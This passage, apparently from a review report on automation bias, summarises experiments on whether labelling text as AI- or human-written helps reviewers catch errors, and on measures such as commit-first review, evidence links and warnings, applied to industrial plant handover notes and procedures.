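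The list of right and wrong answers made the fair mark easy to work out, so the experiment measured reluctance to overrule a grader more than the ability to find an error. The researchers acknowledge this and add that real tools come with explanations and a track record, and that real reviewers get tired and run short of time.

Because every mark was wrong, the results can't show whether teachers were worse at telling wrong marks from correct ones when the marks were labelled as AI (sensitivity) or were just less willing to change any mark with that label (criterion). There were also no unlabelled marks for comparison, so the AI label may have discouraged corrections or the colleague's label may have encouraged them.

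### Readers judging arguments

An experiment that included an unlabelled group suggests that the human label is the problem. In January 2026, Nahar, Tripto and colleagues asked 505 American adults to read 32 comments on news stories and rate the logic of each from 1 to 5 (*Label Over Logic?*, 2026). Participants first read a short introduction to fallacies. Half the comments contained a fallacy, such as arguing that a practice must be right because it is traditional, or generalising from a few cases.

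Each participant saw either the same label on every comment or no labels. In fact, people had written all of the comments with help from AI.

| Label | Average rating of fallacious comments | Trust in the writer |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 3.35 | 3.69 |
| Human with AI assistance | 3.37 | 3.39 |
| AI with human assistance | 2.59 | 3.06 |
| AI | 2.53 | 2.93 |
| None | 2.40 | 2.83 |

People rated fallacious comments almost a point higher when the label put a human first. They were no stricter with the AI label than with no label. If that pattern holds elsewhere, reviewers can be less strict with text labelled as human without being stricter with text labelled as AI.

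The label made no significant difference to ratings of sound comments, which averaged 3.84, but the gap between sound and fallacious comments shrank from about 1.4 points with no label to about 0.5 with a human one. The ratings don't allow an exact calculation of sensitivity, but they suggest that people became worse at telling good arguments from bad, and not just more generous, since generosity alone should have raised the ratings of sound comments too.

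Participants in the two groups with human-first labels also finished sooner, in about 25 minutes compared with 28. They were about as confident as the other labelled groups, so they would have had little reason to suspect that they were missing more errors.

The label "human with AI assistance" matters most for plants. Participants told Nahar and colleagues that it meant a person's ideas polished by AI, while "AI with human assistance" meant an AI's ideas refined by a person. A handover note that software compiled and a supervisor lightly edited fits the second description. A plant might be tempted to label it "prepared by the shift supervisor with AI assistance", but readers in this experiment treated that kind of wording like a human label.

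The result may not carry over to industrial plants. The participants were members of the public judging short comments, and a far larger share of these were faulty than would be in any plant document. It is also unclear why the unlabelled group was so strict. Most people would presumably guess that a person had written an ordinary news comment, yet labelling the comments as human-written raised the ratings of bad ones by almost a point. People may have read "written by human" as an endorsement, or the unlabelled group may have suspected AI. Without knowing which, it is hard to predict how a familiar colleague's name would affect reviewers.

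Nahar and colleagues also had three language models from 2025 rate the same comments under the same labels. The labels hardly affected their ratings. Gemini 2.5 Flash best separated sound comments from fallacious ones, with a gap of about 1.2 points, slightly smaller than the gap for people who saw no labels.

### Physicians given advice

The oldest evidence on this question comes from medicine. In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) gave 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine eight chest X-rays, each with a suggested diagnosis that was right in six cases and wrong in two. Human experts had written all the advice, but half the participants believed it came from an AI system and half believed it came from an experienced radiologist.

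Radiologists rated the advice as poorer when it carried the AI label, but the other physicians did not. The label did not significantly affect either group's diagnoses, whether the advice was right or wrong. Wrong advice led to many wrong diagnoses under both labels. About 28% of the radiologists and 42% of the other physicians gave a wrong diagnosis every time the advice was wrong.

The radiologists' lower opinion of the AI therefore didn't help them catch its apparent mistakes. Gaube and colleagues suggest that the difference in ratings may have been too small to affect decisions, or that some radiologists gave the ratings they thought they should. With only two wrong suggestions per person, the experiment could also have missed a modest effect.

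A newer Danish experiment, reported in *AI adoption by human experts* (Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich, 2026), found that a label can change how much weight doctors give to a result. In late 2025, the researchers gave 372 family doctors six written cases of a possible urinary infection. The doctors estimated the chance of infection, saw a test result, and estimated again. Some saw a result from a urine dipstick, a test they use routinely, and others saw one from an imaginary AI tool that made predictions from the patient's records.

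The researchers described the dipstick and the AI as equally accurate, each detecting 80% of infections and correctly clearing 60% of patients who had none. If a patient starts with a 50% chance of infection, a positive result from either should raise it to 67%, and a negative one should lower it to 25%. The doctors moved their estimates by an average of 18.5 percentage points for the dipstick and 10.9 for the AI, a 41% smaller change. About a third of the doctors (34.1%) largely ignored the AI's results, while only 6.7% largely ignored the dipstick's.

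Distrust of this kind is different from checking, because a doctor who ignores a result without finding anything wrong with it will also ignore correct results. In this experiment, the doctors gave too little weight to the AI's negative results in particular. They were 15 percentage points less likely to drop a planned antibiotic after a negative AI result than after a negative dipstick.

The experiment compares AI with a physical test, not with a person. Doctors have used the test for years but had just heard of the AI tool, so some of the difference may come from unfamiliarity. The experiment also can't show whether the label helped anyone catch errors, because the cases had no known right answer.

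### Opinions of labelled work

Many more studies ask people what they think of labelled text. In 2024, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt showed 3,861 British adults an article about universal basic income (*AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, 2025). Adding a line that credited it to ChatGPT lowered its perceived accuracy by 0.16 on a five-point scale. Hazra and colleagues cite experiments by Fiedler and Döpke in which readers preferred passages from German theses when the label named a human author, even if the label was false. These results show that people think a little less of text with an AI label, but not that they find more of its mistakes, and the radiologists' results are a reason not to assume they do.

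Even that lower opinion may fade as people get used to AI. In *Where AI Use Is Normalized*, Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026) had 447 software engineers at Microsoft each review four short pieces of code, three of which contained deliberate errors. Each piece came with a message stating whether its author had used AI to help write it. This information made no detectable difference to the engineers' ratings of the code or its author, or to the number of comments they left.

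Almost all of these engineers (97.8%) used AI to write code themselves. Butler and colleagues contrast them with reviewers at a large Chinese technology company, where Gai and colleagues found that AI users seemed less competent only to coworkers who had not adopted AI. Some of the Microsoft engineers may also never have noticed the line, since the researchers didn't check this directly.

The engineers did rate identical code slightly higher when its author was a principal engineer than when the author was at the lowest grade, though they commented on it just as often. A senior engineer's name on a machine-drafted procedure might similarly raise reviewers' opinion of it.

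Butler and colleagues report only how many comments the engineers made, not how many of the planted errors they found. With that second figure, their study could have been the best available test of whether a label helps professionals catch errors in their own field.

### Why the results conflict

One possible reason is that the teachers were checking a number while Nahar and colleagues' participants were judging arguments, and people may expect machines to be good with numbers and bad with reasoning. Two findings count against this explanation. The AI label had its clearest effect on humanities teachers and almost none on science and mathematics teachers, which a general respect for machine arithmetic would not predict. The Danish doctors discounted the AI even though its output was a simple positive or negative based on a statistical prediction. If the distinction matters at all, reviewers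 would treat different parts of most plant documents differently, because a procedure contains both pressure limits and reasons for the order of its steps.

The difference between professionals and the public doesn't explain much either. The teachers, radiologists, Danish doctors and Microsoft engineers were all professionals doing familiar work, yet the AI label made the teachers correct less, made the Danish doctors discount a result, and had no detectable effect on the radiologists' diagnoses or the engineers' reviews.

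Perceived competence looks more promising, since people ought to check a source more carefully if they think it is bad at the job. This fits the Danish doctors, who were more likely to ignore the AI tool if they expressed scepticism about it or complained that they couldn't see how it worked. It doesn't fit the teachers or the radiologists, who rated the AI lower but deferred to it at least as much as to a person. People may think poorly of AI in general and still doubt their own grounds for overruling it in a particular case.

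Only Goulas and colleagues varied the direction of the error, which may prove important. Teachers let a machine's strict judgements stand more readily than a colleague's. Something similar might explain why the Danish doctors gave less weight to AI results against treatment than to those in favour of it. But Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich doubt that caution was the reason. The doctors moved their estimates by about the same amount after positive and negative AI results, as though they hadn't realised that a negative result was more informative. With the dipstick, by contrast, they had learned in training that a negative result is good at ruling out infection.

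If people do accept strictness from machines, reviewers would be more likely to miss errors that make a draft too cautious. A reviewer might query a machine-drafted step that lets a pump restart without a gas test, but leave in an unnecessary shutdown or a pressure limit set too low. Such errors look safe, but an unnecessary shutdown has its own hazards, and operators who keep meeting pointless steps may start skipping the ones that matter.

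Some of the conflict is probably also due to the experiments making different comparisons. Goulas and colleagues compared AI with a colleague, the Danish experiment compared it with a trusted test, and Nahar and colleagues included a group with no label. An AI label can appear to make people more lenient, harsher or neither, depending on what they think of the alternative. In a plant, the alternative is usually a named colleague whose work the reader already knows, and none of these experiments used one.

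### Documents, passages and checks

A source label can cover a whole document, individual passages or the checks that someone has made. Most of these experiments tested labels on whole documents, which are the easiest to add but don't help the reader find which line is wrong. If the same software drafts every handover note, every note will carry the same label, and after a few weeks it will give the incoming shift no reason to read one note differently from another.

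Labels can show readers which passages to check, and the programmers spent longer on code with an AI label, which suggests that readers do look more closely at labelled material. But labels may also make readers less careful with unlabelled material. In Höltervennhoff and colleagues' experiment, people who saw labels on AI-generated pictures became more likely to believe false claims that came with ordinary, unlabelled photographs. The researchers suggest that people took the lack of a label as a sign that the post could be trusted, or that the labels drew their attention away from older kinds of deception.

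Höltervennhoff and colleagues note that an experiment on news headlines found no such effect, so the effect may be weaker for text. But a half machine-drafted handover note carries the same risk. Human-written text needs checking too. In *What's the Difference Between Professional Human and Machine Translation?* (2020), ten professional translators who didn't know the source of each passage edited human translations almost as much as machine ones. Machine translation has improved since then, and some of the edits may have been matters of taste.

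Passage labels are also hard to keep accurate. If a supervisor corrects the valve number in a machine-drafted sentence, the sentence is partly the supervisor's, and any rule about when to remove the label will be arbitrary. Readers may not allow for labelling mistakes. When Höltervennhoff and colleagues put the wrong label on a third of the posts, participants still used the labels to judge which claims were true.

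A label could instead record what someone has verified, for example "valve numbers checked against the isolation drawing, 05.40". None of these experiments tested such a label, but it should be more useful than the author's name. If, as before, 2% of a machine's statements and 0.5% of a colleague's are wrong, and a check catches 70% of errors, then checking and correcting the machine's statements lowers their error rate to 0.6%, about the same as that of the colleague's unchecked statements. A reader who knows only who wrote each statement would still spend most of the available time on the machine's.

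Unlike passage labels, verification labels can also cover omissions. A statement that someone has compared every log entry with the note would cover the smell at pump B's seal, which the note left out.

A "checked" label carries its own risk, since a reader who sees it has a good reason not to check again. Skipping the second check is sensible if the first was thorough, but some of the Berlin students opened every reading they needed and still missed the contradiction. The label would have recorded their checks as complete. Recording what the person compared, and with what, is safer than recording a general approval.

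Readers may also ignore accurate information about a source. In a later part of the Danish experiment, doctors saw an AI result and a dipstick result together. Some learned that the AI had already used the dipstick result, so the dipstick added little or nothing, and a reminder of this appeared on every case. They moved their estimates about as far as doctors who believed the two results were independent. A supervisor could make the same mistake by treating a draft that matches the log as a second confirmation of a valve position, when the software had copied the position from the log.

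### Evidence from plants

Nobody appears to have published an experiment like these with plant operators, or a before-and-after study from a plant that introduced source labels. The process-control simulations come closest to operators' work, but the researchers did not vary the source of the diagnosis.

Plants also differ from most of these experiments because they already put human labels on nearly everything. An approved procedure normally names the people who wrote, reviewed and approved it. If Nahar and colleagues' result applies, reviewers may already be checking less carefully because of those names, and adding "AI-assisted" beside them might do little to change that. Removing the names would be a poor remedy, because an operator who doubts a step needs to know whom to ask.

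The teachers had the right answers next to the wrong mark, but an operator has to find the log, the drawing or the valve to check a note against. A label that prompts a supervisor to check these could raise sensitivity more than any label did in these experiments. If it only makes the supervisor reread the note more suspiciously, it will probably produce more queries about awkward wording and leave the valve 131 error uncorrected.

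## Which errors get past reviewers, whoever they think the author is?

Reviewers tend to miss errors that look normal. In the largest experiment on the subject, most people noticed a wrong digit, but fewer than a third noticed a figure that broke the rules for a valid answer. Reviewers also miss what a draft leaves out. Office workers noticed fewer of a proposal's flaws after AI had polished the writing.

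Errors got past reviewers in all of the studies in this section. The crowdworkers and family doctors knew or believed that AI had produced what they were checking, the office staff believed a colleague had sent it, and the police supervisors did not know. None of the studies compared the effects of different beliefs about the author, so they can't show that the perceived author makes no difference.

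### Wrong digits and broken rules

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked 2,784 people in the United States to check figures from company reports on greenhouse gas emissions. Each screen showed a table from a report and a statement such as "The 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533, according to the AI." The scope is the category of emission: direct (1), from purchased electricity (2), or other indirect (3). Participants marked each figure as correct or incorrect.

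The researchers wrote the statements themselves, without AI, and included the kinds of error that language models had made on similar tables. After three opening tables, everyone checked seven more, four of which came with a wrong figure.

| What was wrong with the figure | How often people flagged it | A similar error in a plant |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong digit or spelling | 82% | Valve 131 in place of valve 113 |
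| Right figure for a different year or scope | About 77% | Pump A's pressure given for pump B |
| Figure that broke the definition rules | 31% | A line called isolated with one valve shut, where the site requires two |

People only had to compare two numbers to catch a wrong digit. To catch a figure from the wrong year, they also had to read the table's headings. To catch the third kind of error, they had to understand a definition, for example that a figure must cover the whole company. People missed these errors even though they had all the evidence they needed, including the rules at the bottom of every screen. However, each rate comes from very few tables, so some of the gap between the rates may be due to those particular tables.

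Lack of knowledge also led people to reject a correct figure. The statement about the phone company BlackBerry was correct, but recognising that took some knowledge of the two ways to count emissions from electricity, and only 21% of people got it right.

Operators know their plant far better than crowdworkers know emissions accounting, so they should catch more errors of the third kind. But they may catch fewer wrong digits, because a supervisor usually has to open a separate log to check a number, while Beck and colleagues put the source table on the same screen as the statement.

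The participants spent an average of 54 seconds on wrong figures and 55 seconds on right ones. They also took the same time whether they answered correctly or not. A plant that timed its reviewers would probably learn little about which errors they had caught.

### Effort and attitudes

Half the participants, chosen at random, had to type in the right value whenever they marked a figure as wrong. They flagged fewer figures than the other half, so they missed more errors but also rejected fewer correct figures. Their overall accuracy was slightly higher (68% compared with 66%), but that difference disappeared in an analysis that adjusted for age, sex, ethnicity, attitudes to AI and time spent.

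The extra work therefore seems to have made people readier to accept figures without changing how well they could tell right ones from wrong ones. In the abstract of the journal version, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2026) mention only the harmful half of this result, that people accepted more wrong figures. That is the half that matters for a plant, because missing an isolation error is far worse than raising an unnecessary query. Correcting a procedure can also take much more work than typing a number, so the effect could be larger for procedures.

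Attitudes to AI predicted performance better than age, sex or ethnicity did. A week before the task, 1,230 of the participants answered six questions about AI and automation. The more sceptical ones caught more errors, wrongly rejected more correct figures, and were more accurate overall. The researchers could not assign attitudes at random, so the cause may be something else that sceptical people have in common.

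The higher accuracy is also partly a product of the test. Four of the seven figures were wrong, so rejecting every one would have scored 57% and accepting every one would have scored 43%. Leaning towards doubt raised people's scores even if they were no better at telling which figures were wrong. In a handover note where 2% of the statements are wrong, the same leaning would catch more errors but lower the share of correct decisions. A plant may well want that trade-off for isolations and open permits, but the experiment is not good evidence that sceptics are better at telling correct statements from wrong ones.

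Half the participants could win a 75 pence bonus for finishing in the most accurate 10%, but they did no better than the rest. Beck and colleagues suggest that the bonus was too small or that people were already trying hard.

It also made no difference whether the first three figures were all correct or all wrong. This is surprising, since an early failure made the Berlin students check their diagnostic aid more carefully. Perhaps many participants didn't notice the early errors. People can only learn from a tool's failure if they recognise it, and a wrong sentence in a handover note is much easier to overlook than a repair that doesn't work.

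### Polished drafts

An operator's rough log often shows where the writer was unsure, for example with a question mark after a reading or a sentence that trails off. Software that turns the log into tidy prose can remove those signs without changing any facts.

The software company Atlassian tested whether polish hides flaws by having 903 office workers review a colleague's proposal for reducing requests to an IT help desk. The proposal had two serious flaws. It called for a self-help website but included no plan for getting staff to use it, and it measured success by visits to the site instead of by the fall in requests. Some reviewers saw a rough version and others one that AI had polished.

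Reviewers of the polished version were 22% less likely to notice the missing plan and 15% less likely to notice the wrong measure. They were also 18% less willing to give feedback. These are relative figures, and Atlassian does not publish the rates behind them, so a 22% drop could mean a fall from 50% to 39% or from 10% to about 8%. A language model classified the reviewers' written answers.

Reviewers found less in the polished version than in the rough one, even though they spent 62% longer on it and read it 31% more slowly. This counts against the obvious explanation that people relax because polished text is easy to read. If the 31% refers to words per minute, the polished version was also about 12% longer than the rough one (1.62 × 0.69 ≈ 1.12).

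Reviewers were 2.5 times as likely to rate the polished version as close to final, and 1.7 times as likely to agree that its author had put in a lot of effort. They may have felt it was too late to raise basic objections, or that a hard-working colleague must have thought of them already. The heavier prose may also have tired them out. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

There is little other direct evidence. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, calls it plausible that confident, fluent language makes automation bias more likely, but found no study that had tested this directly.

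A third group saw the polished proposal marked "Status: Early Draft", with a request for feedback. They were as willing to criticise it as readers of the rough version were, and the share who thought the proposal was nearly final fell from 37% to 21%. Atlassian concludes that the label almost entirely removes the effect of polish. However, it doesn't report how many flaws this group found, which is what matters most to a plant. The request for feedback may also have caused most of the change.

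That label described the draft's status, not its author, so it is not a source label. It would suit a procedure awaiting approval much better than a handover note, because the incoming shift has to act on the note whatever its status.

Atlassian also reports that polish made no meaningful difference to how well managers and people aged 46 and over caught errors, while the youngest and most junior staff became much less likely to catch them. That would be good news for plants whose reviewers are mostly senior, but Atlassian sells workplace software and doesn't publish detection rates for these groups either.

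*Augmentation or erosion?* describes a better-documented experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which experience protected reviewers only partly. 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The suggestions were categories rather than prose, so polished writing can't explain the errors.

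### Police reports

Axon, which makes police body cameras, sells Draft One, a program that drafts an officer's report from the camera's audio. For the police study, Adams and colleagues (2026) recruited 92 American police supervisors with an average of nearly 22 years' experience of approving reports. The supervisors made 354 evaluations of 80 reports without knowing which ones involved AI. According to the ACLU, a civil-liberties group that campaigns against these tools, 20 of the 80 did.

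The supervisors rated the AI-assisted reports lower on accuracy than the unassisted ones. The estimated effect would move a typical report from about the 50th percentile to the 36th. Ratings of overall quality did not differ reliably, and the supervisors approved about 22% of each kind. When asked which reports involved AI, they did no better than chance.

The ACLU takes the accuracy ratings as a sign that polished AI prose does not fool experienced managers. Adams and colleagues read the results the opposite way because they put more weight on the approvals. The supervisors also rated the AI-assisted reports as less complete, as one would expect from a tool that works only from a transcript, yet they approved them just as often.

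The second reading matters more to plants, since a reviewer's doubts don't prevent harm if the document is still approved. But the evidence for either reading is weak. Accuracy was one of six ratings, and it would not be unusual for at least one of the six to show a difference this large by chance (p = 0.038 for accuracy alone). The researchers add that all six ratings were lower for AI, which would happen by chance only about 3% of the time if the ratings were independent. They are surely not independent, because a supervisor who dislikes a report will tend to rate it lower on everything.

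The equal approval rates are uncertain too. If supervisors evaluated each report about equally often, only about 88 of the evaluations were of AI-assisted reports, and the true approval rates could differ by about ten percentage points in either direction. The accuracy scores are supervisors' impressions, not counts of errors.

An earlier study by the developers of a different tool had a more favourable result. *Auto-Drafting Police Reports from Noisy ASR Outputs* (2025) compares 113 pairs of reports that officers wrote with and without the developers' software. Experts who did not know which was which rated the assisted reports higher for terminology (4.20 compared with 3.97) and coherence (4.05 compared with 3.75). The other four ratings hardly differed, so the software seems to have improved mainly the way the reports read.

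Reviewers can easily mistake good writing for good content. In WXYZ's *Michigan officers turn to AI for police reports*, an undersheriff says that prosecutors like AI reports because they are typically more thorough than those officers type. Adams, a former police officer, argues in RTI International's podcast *Just Letting AI Write Your Reports* (2026) that wrong or missing facts cause officers trouble in court, and has never seen a misspelt word do so.

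The missing facts are often things the officer saw. In the same podcast, former deputy police chief Christian Quinn gives the example of a suspect who was sweating and looking around. A transcript includes neither detail, and the draft reads well without them. A handover note that software compiles from typed records also leaves out anything the operator saw but didn't type.

### Doctors' replies to patients

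Biro and colleagues (2025) tested whether doctors would correct faulty AI-drafted replies to patients before sending them. According to the PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, they gave 20 primary care doctors 18 patient messages, each with a drafted reply. Four of the drafts contained a factual error or a potentially harmful omission. On average, the doctors failed to fix two-thirds of these, and only one doctor fixed all four.

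Each faulty draft got past 13 to 15 of the 20 doctors. epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025) adds that 35% to 45% of faulty drafts were sent unedited, which is about 7 to 9 doctors per draft. So for any given draft, between 4 and 8 doctors changed the wording but left the error in, and an edit history would have shown that they had worked on the text.

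Ninety percent of the doctors agreed that the drafts were trustworthy, and 75% that they were safe to use. This was reasonable, since 14 of the 18 drafts had no planted error. But staff opinion is a poor guide to whether a drafting tool works. Adams says in the RTI International podcast that about half the officers in an earlier trial of Draft One thought it had saved them time, although the trial found no saving.

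This small simulation had only four faulty drafts, and no doctor reviewed the same errors in a colleague's draft reply. It shows that doctors often let serious errors through in machine drafts, but not whether they would have caught more in a colleague's. It also doesn't show whether omissions were harder to catch than wrong facts.

### Staying inside the draft's frame

A draft that looks complete also affects what its reader looks for, so a supervisor who checks the invented handover note line by line can still miss that it leaves out the smell at pump B's seal.

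The best direct evidence that omissions get past reviewers is still Skitka's flight simulation, where students with an automated aid missed far more of the events it failed to announce than students without one. In Atlassian's experiment, polish also reduced detection of a missing plan slightly more than detection of a wrong measure, though the difference may be due to chance.

Siddique (2026), in *The Competence Shadow*, turns this idea into a mathematical theory for safety engineering. The "shadow" is the narrowing of an engineer's thinking after reading an AI's hazard analysis. Siddique, an independent researcher in Canada, proposes four causes:

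- The engineer thinks in the draft's categories, so hazards of other kinds are harder to imagine.
- Checking the listed hazards takes up most of the effort, because it is a limited task with visible progress, while searching for missing ones is open-ended.
- When the engineer does think of a hazard that the AI didn't list, self-doubt may lead them to drop it.
- Managers see the software produce a draft in minutes and allow less time for the whole job.

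The theory treats each cause as a fraction of the engineer's ability that remains, and multiplies the fractions together. If the software finds a share A of the real hazards, the engineer alone would find a share H, and s is the product of the four fractions, then

share of hazards found = A + (1 − A) × s × H

In Siddique's worked example, the software finds 65% of the hazards and an engineer working alone would find 85%. The four fractions are 0.8, 0.3, 0.7 and 0.6, which multiply to about 0.10. The result is 0.65 + 0.35 × 0.10 × 0.85 ≈ 0.68, so the engineer and the software together find 68% of the hazards, fewer than the engineer would have found alone. The losses build up like this:

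| Causes included so far | Hazards found |
|---|---|
| None | 94.8% |
| Thinking in the draft's categories (0.8) | 88.8% |
| Spending only 30% of the effort on new hazards (0.3) | 72.1% |
| Dropping 30% of the hazards the AI didn't list (0.7) | 70.0% |
| Having 40% less time (0.6) | 68.0% |

Nobody has measured these fractions in safety engineering, as Siddique acknowledges, so the paper uses values that seemed consistent with research on automation bias. The 68% therefore illustrates a possible effect rather than estimating the actual one. The paper also cites a field experiment in which 758 consultants did 19 percentage points worse with AI on tasks beyond the AI's ability. That drop was measured, but the experiment doesn't show that a narrowed search caused it.

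The largest loss in the table comes from assuming that an engineer who spends 30% of the effort on new hazards will find only 30% as many. But people probably find the more obvious hazards first. If an engineer instead finds the same proportion of the remaining hazards each hour, at a rate that would find 85% in the full time, the total rises from 68% to about 71% with Siddique's other values unchanged. That is still well below 85%, so the shortfall doesn't depend on this assumption.

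The quality of the software matters much more. Siddique says the software must find 74% of hazards before reviewing its draft is as good as working alone. That figure appears to be a mistake, because the paper's own formula gives about 84%. If the software found 90%, the total would be about 91%, even if the reviewer added almost nothing. Better models could therefore make reviewing a draft safer than working alone, but the reviewer would still miss nearly all the hazards that the software missed.

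The formula counts only hazards found, so it leaves out the effect of false ones. That effect could be large, since most of the scenarios in the worksheets that Lee and colleagues tested were invalid. A reviewer who has to remove the invalid ones has even less time to look for new hazards.

Siddique also compares different ways of working. An engineer who does the analysis first and then asks the AI for gaps finds 90% of the hazards, because the engineer finishes searching before seeing a draft that could narrow the search. Three engineers and an AI working separately find 88%. That figure should be compared with the about 73% that three reviewers would find by checking an AI draft, not with the 68% for a single reviewer. These totals also depend on values that nobody has measured, but a plant can choose the order of the steps.

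Two of the four causes depend on who people think wrote the draft. An engineer may be quicker to drop a hazard if they think the AI has processed far more analyses than they have, and managers cut the schedule because they know software wrote the draft. The other two should apply in much the same way to a colleague's draft or last year's version of the same procedure. In Cattarin's figures, the most common cause of failure was a situation the procedure didn't cover, and people presumably wrote and reviewed most of those procedures.

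## What else helps reviewers catch errors?

Reviewers seem to do better when they write down their own view before reading a machine's answer. They also catch more errors when given passages from the source than when given a second AI's opinion. Warnings about machine error work less reliably, and a second reader often adds less than people expect. Nobody appears to have tested any of these measures on plant procedures or handover notes, and most participants in the studies were students or members of the public.

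### Writing down a view before reading the draft

People who see an answer first tend to start from it and adjust too little, which psychologists call anchoring. Commit-first review is meant to prevent this by having reviewers record their own judgment before they see the machine's.

In the first of two experiments in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024), 150 people in Spain judged three criminal cases from witness statements. A supposed AI system rated each defendant's probability of guilt, correctly in the first two cases and wrongly in the third. About half the participants judged each case before seeing the rating, and the rest judged it afterwards. The wrong rating made people less accurate, particularly those who saw it before judging.

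The researchers modelled the task on RisCanvi, a system that predicts whether inmates in Catalonia will reoffend. Officials see its rating and confirm or change it, much as a supervisor approves or edits a draft. They disagree with it 3.2% of the time, although only about 18% of the inmates it rates as high-risk reoffend.

A machine can't influence a judgment made before its answer is seen, so the harder test is whether people keep a sound judgment afterwards. Agudo and colleagues describe two relevant earlier experiments. Green and Chen asked people how likely defendants were to miss court or be arrested before trial. The most accurate group made an estimate, saw the algorithm's, and then estimated again. Buçinca and colleagues asked people to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in a dish. Those who chose before seeing the AI's answer followed its wrong advice less often, though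 they still followed some of it.

Before the software shows the draft of a handover note, the outgoing supervisor could spend two minutes listing what is running, what is out of service, what someone has switched off and what the next shift should worry about. This restores some of the preparation that supervisors skip when software compiles the note. However, it noticeably lengthens a five- or ten-minute review, and a tired supervisor may forget the same item that the draft omits. The incoming shift can't make the list properly because it doesn't yet know the state of the plant.

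The reviewer of a procedure has more time and could list the expected hazards and isolations before opening the draft. Siddique also favours this order, in an untested model of hazard analysis.

### Linking each sentence to its evidence

Linking each sentence to its log entry or drawing makes checking easier, so people will probably check more. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) compared three kinds of support for checking. They asked 162 Americans to judge AI answers to questions about three news articles on threatened animals, such as where a study took place or what it found. About 30% of the answers were wrong. One group had the full article, another had the three most relevant paragraphs, and the third had an explanation that supposedly came from a different AI.

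| What people had to check against | Time per correct judgment | Wrong answers caught | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 46 seconds | 74% | 9% |
| Three paragraphs | 33 seconds | 81% | 16% |
| AI explanation | 25 seconds | 41% | 2% |

The last two columns are estimates from the averages that Irons and colleagues report. If 30% of the answers are wrong and people catch a share c of them, then

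accuracy − acceptance rate = 0.3 × (2c − 1)

With the three paragraphs, people were right 83.1% of the time and accepted 64.7% of the answers. The difference is 18.4 percentage points, which makes c about 81%.

On these estimates, sensitivity was nearly the same in all three groups, between 1.8 and 2.0. The AI explanation mainly changed people's criterion, making them much more reluctant to reject an answer. People's overall accuracy and confidence hardly differed between the groups, so a manager would not have noticed the missed errors from either figure.

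People who had only the paragraphs rejected correct answers more often than people with the full article, perhaps because the text they needed was missing. They also did slightly worse when an answer was a list or a summary, though that could be chance. A plant can keep the surrounding text available by having each link open the whole log at the relevant entry.

In the invented note about pumps A and B, a link from "valve 131" to the 22.30 entry would let a reviewer spot the wrong number in seconds. But software can also attach the wrong evidence, as it did when it cited a table that did not contain the Farley station's design pressure. So the work includes testing the links as well as building them.

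Links from the draft to the log can't reveal a left-out item, because there is no sentence to click on, so the software could also list every log entry that the draft doesn't use. That list would include the smell at pump B's seal, but on a busy shift it would also include plenty of trivia. Supervisors might soon stop reading it unless the software put entries about safety first.

### Warnings and short lessons

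In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) report three experiments with an invented medical task. Participants judged whether a patient had a disease by deciding whether a tissue sample had more dark cells or more light ones. An AI advised them on 60 samples. It was right about 50 and wrong about the other 10, which all had the same close ratio of dark to light cells. The table shows how often participants misclassified those 10.

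| Experiment | Participants | No warning | Warning | No AI advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: "20% of the recommendations made by the AI are wrong" | 175 students | 29% | 13% | Not tested |
| 2: general warning that AI can be biased and wrong | 198 online | 30% | 17% | Not tested |
| 3: the same general warning | 243 online | 35% | 32% | 4% |

The warning reduced these errors in the first two experiments but had no significant effect on them in the third, which repeated the second with an extra group. In the second and third experiments combined, people made the error 24% of the time with the general warning and 32% without it. That is a useful reduction, but people with no AI did far better than either group.

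In the first experiment, another group heard that 80% of the recommendations were correct. They misclassified 20% of the difficult samples, compared with 13% for people who heard that 20% of the recommendations were wrong. Vicente and Matute therefore recommend stating the error rate, although the difference between the two groups was not significant.

After the 60 samples, participants in the third experiment classified more samples without the AI's help. On the mix that the AI had always got wrong, the error rate was 15% for people who had been warned, 24% for those who had not, and 6% for those who had never seen the AI's advice. The researchers conclude that the warning kept people from adopting the AI's bias. They may be right, but the difference between the warned and unwarned groups was not statistically significant.

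In the third experiment, more than 80% of the people with AI advice said they had noticed errors, and they estimated the error rate at about 20%, close to the true 17%. Ignorance of the errors was therefore not the main problem, and a plant should expect little benefit from reminding supervisors that the AI makes mistakes.

Warnings may help more when people have to look for information. In *Check the box! How to deal with automation bias* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023), participants chose job applicants with the help of an imperfect AI. Those who had been told about possible system errors checked the applicants' details more thoroughly, and people who checked more thoroughly tended to choose better applicants.

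A short lesson on how people misuse automation can also help, though in Skitka's flight simulation it reduced only commission errors. Warnings and lessons cost almost nothing. A plant could make them more useful by naming the information the software lacks, for example "This software cannot read the permit register. Check it before you sign." The reviewer would then know where to look, though nobody seems to have tested such a specific warning on documents.

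### Personal accountability

People who expect to answer for a decision have more reason to check it. Kupfer and colleagues cite flight-simulation research, apparently the 2000 experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick. Participants showed less automation bias when they were responsible for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions.

Other results are less encouraging. In their own experiment, Kupfer and colleagues told one group that they were responsible for the hiring decision, but this did not make them check more. Mosier and colleagues found that making airline pilots accountable had no significant effect on their performance. But pilots who said they felt accountable double-checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. Similarly, in Skitka's experiment with 80 students, those who felt the automated aid had taken over responsibility made more errors of both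 kinds.

These last two findings are correlations, so careful people may simply be more likely to feel responsible. If feeling responsible does make people more careful, a signature probably isn't enough to create that feeling, because procedures already carry signatures and people can sign from habit. A supervisor who knows that the incoming shift will ask "How do you know pump A is isolated?" has a more immediate reason to check.

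A plant could ask the signer to record which isolations they compared with which drawing. That takes time, and extra work can backfire, as it did when Beck and colleagues made people type in corrections. Holding signers accountable can also be unfair. A supervisor who has five minutes and no access to the permit register can't reasonably answer for an omission they could only have found in the register.

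### Seeded errors

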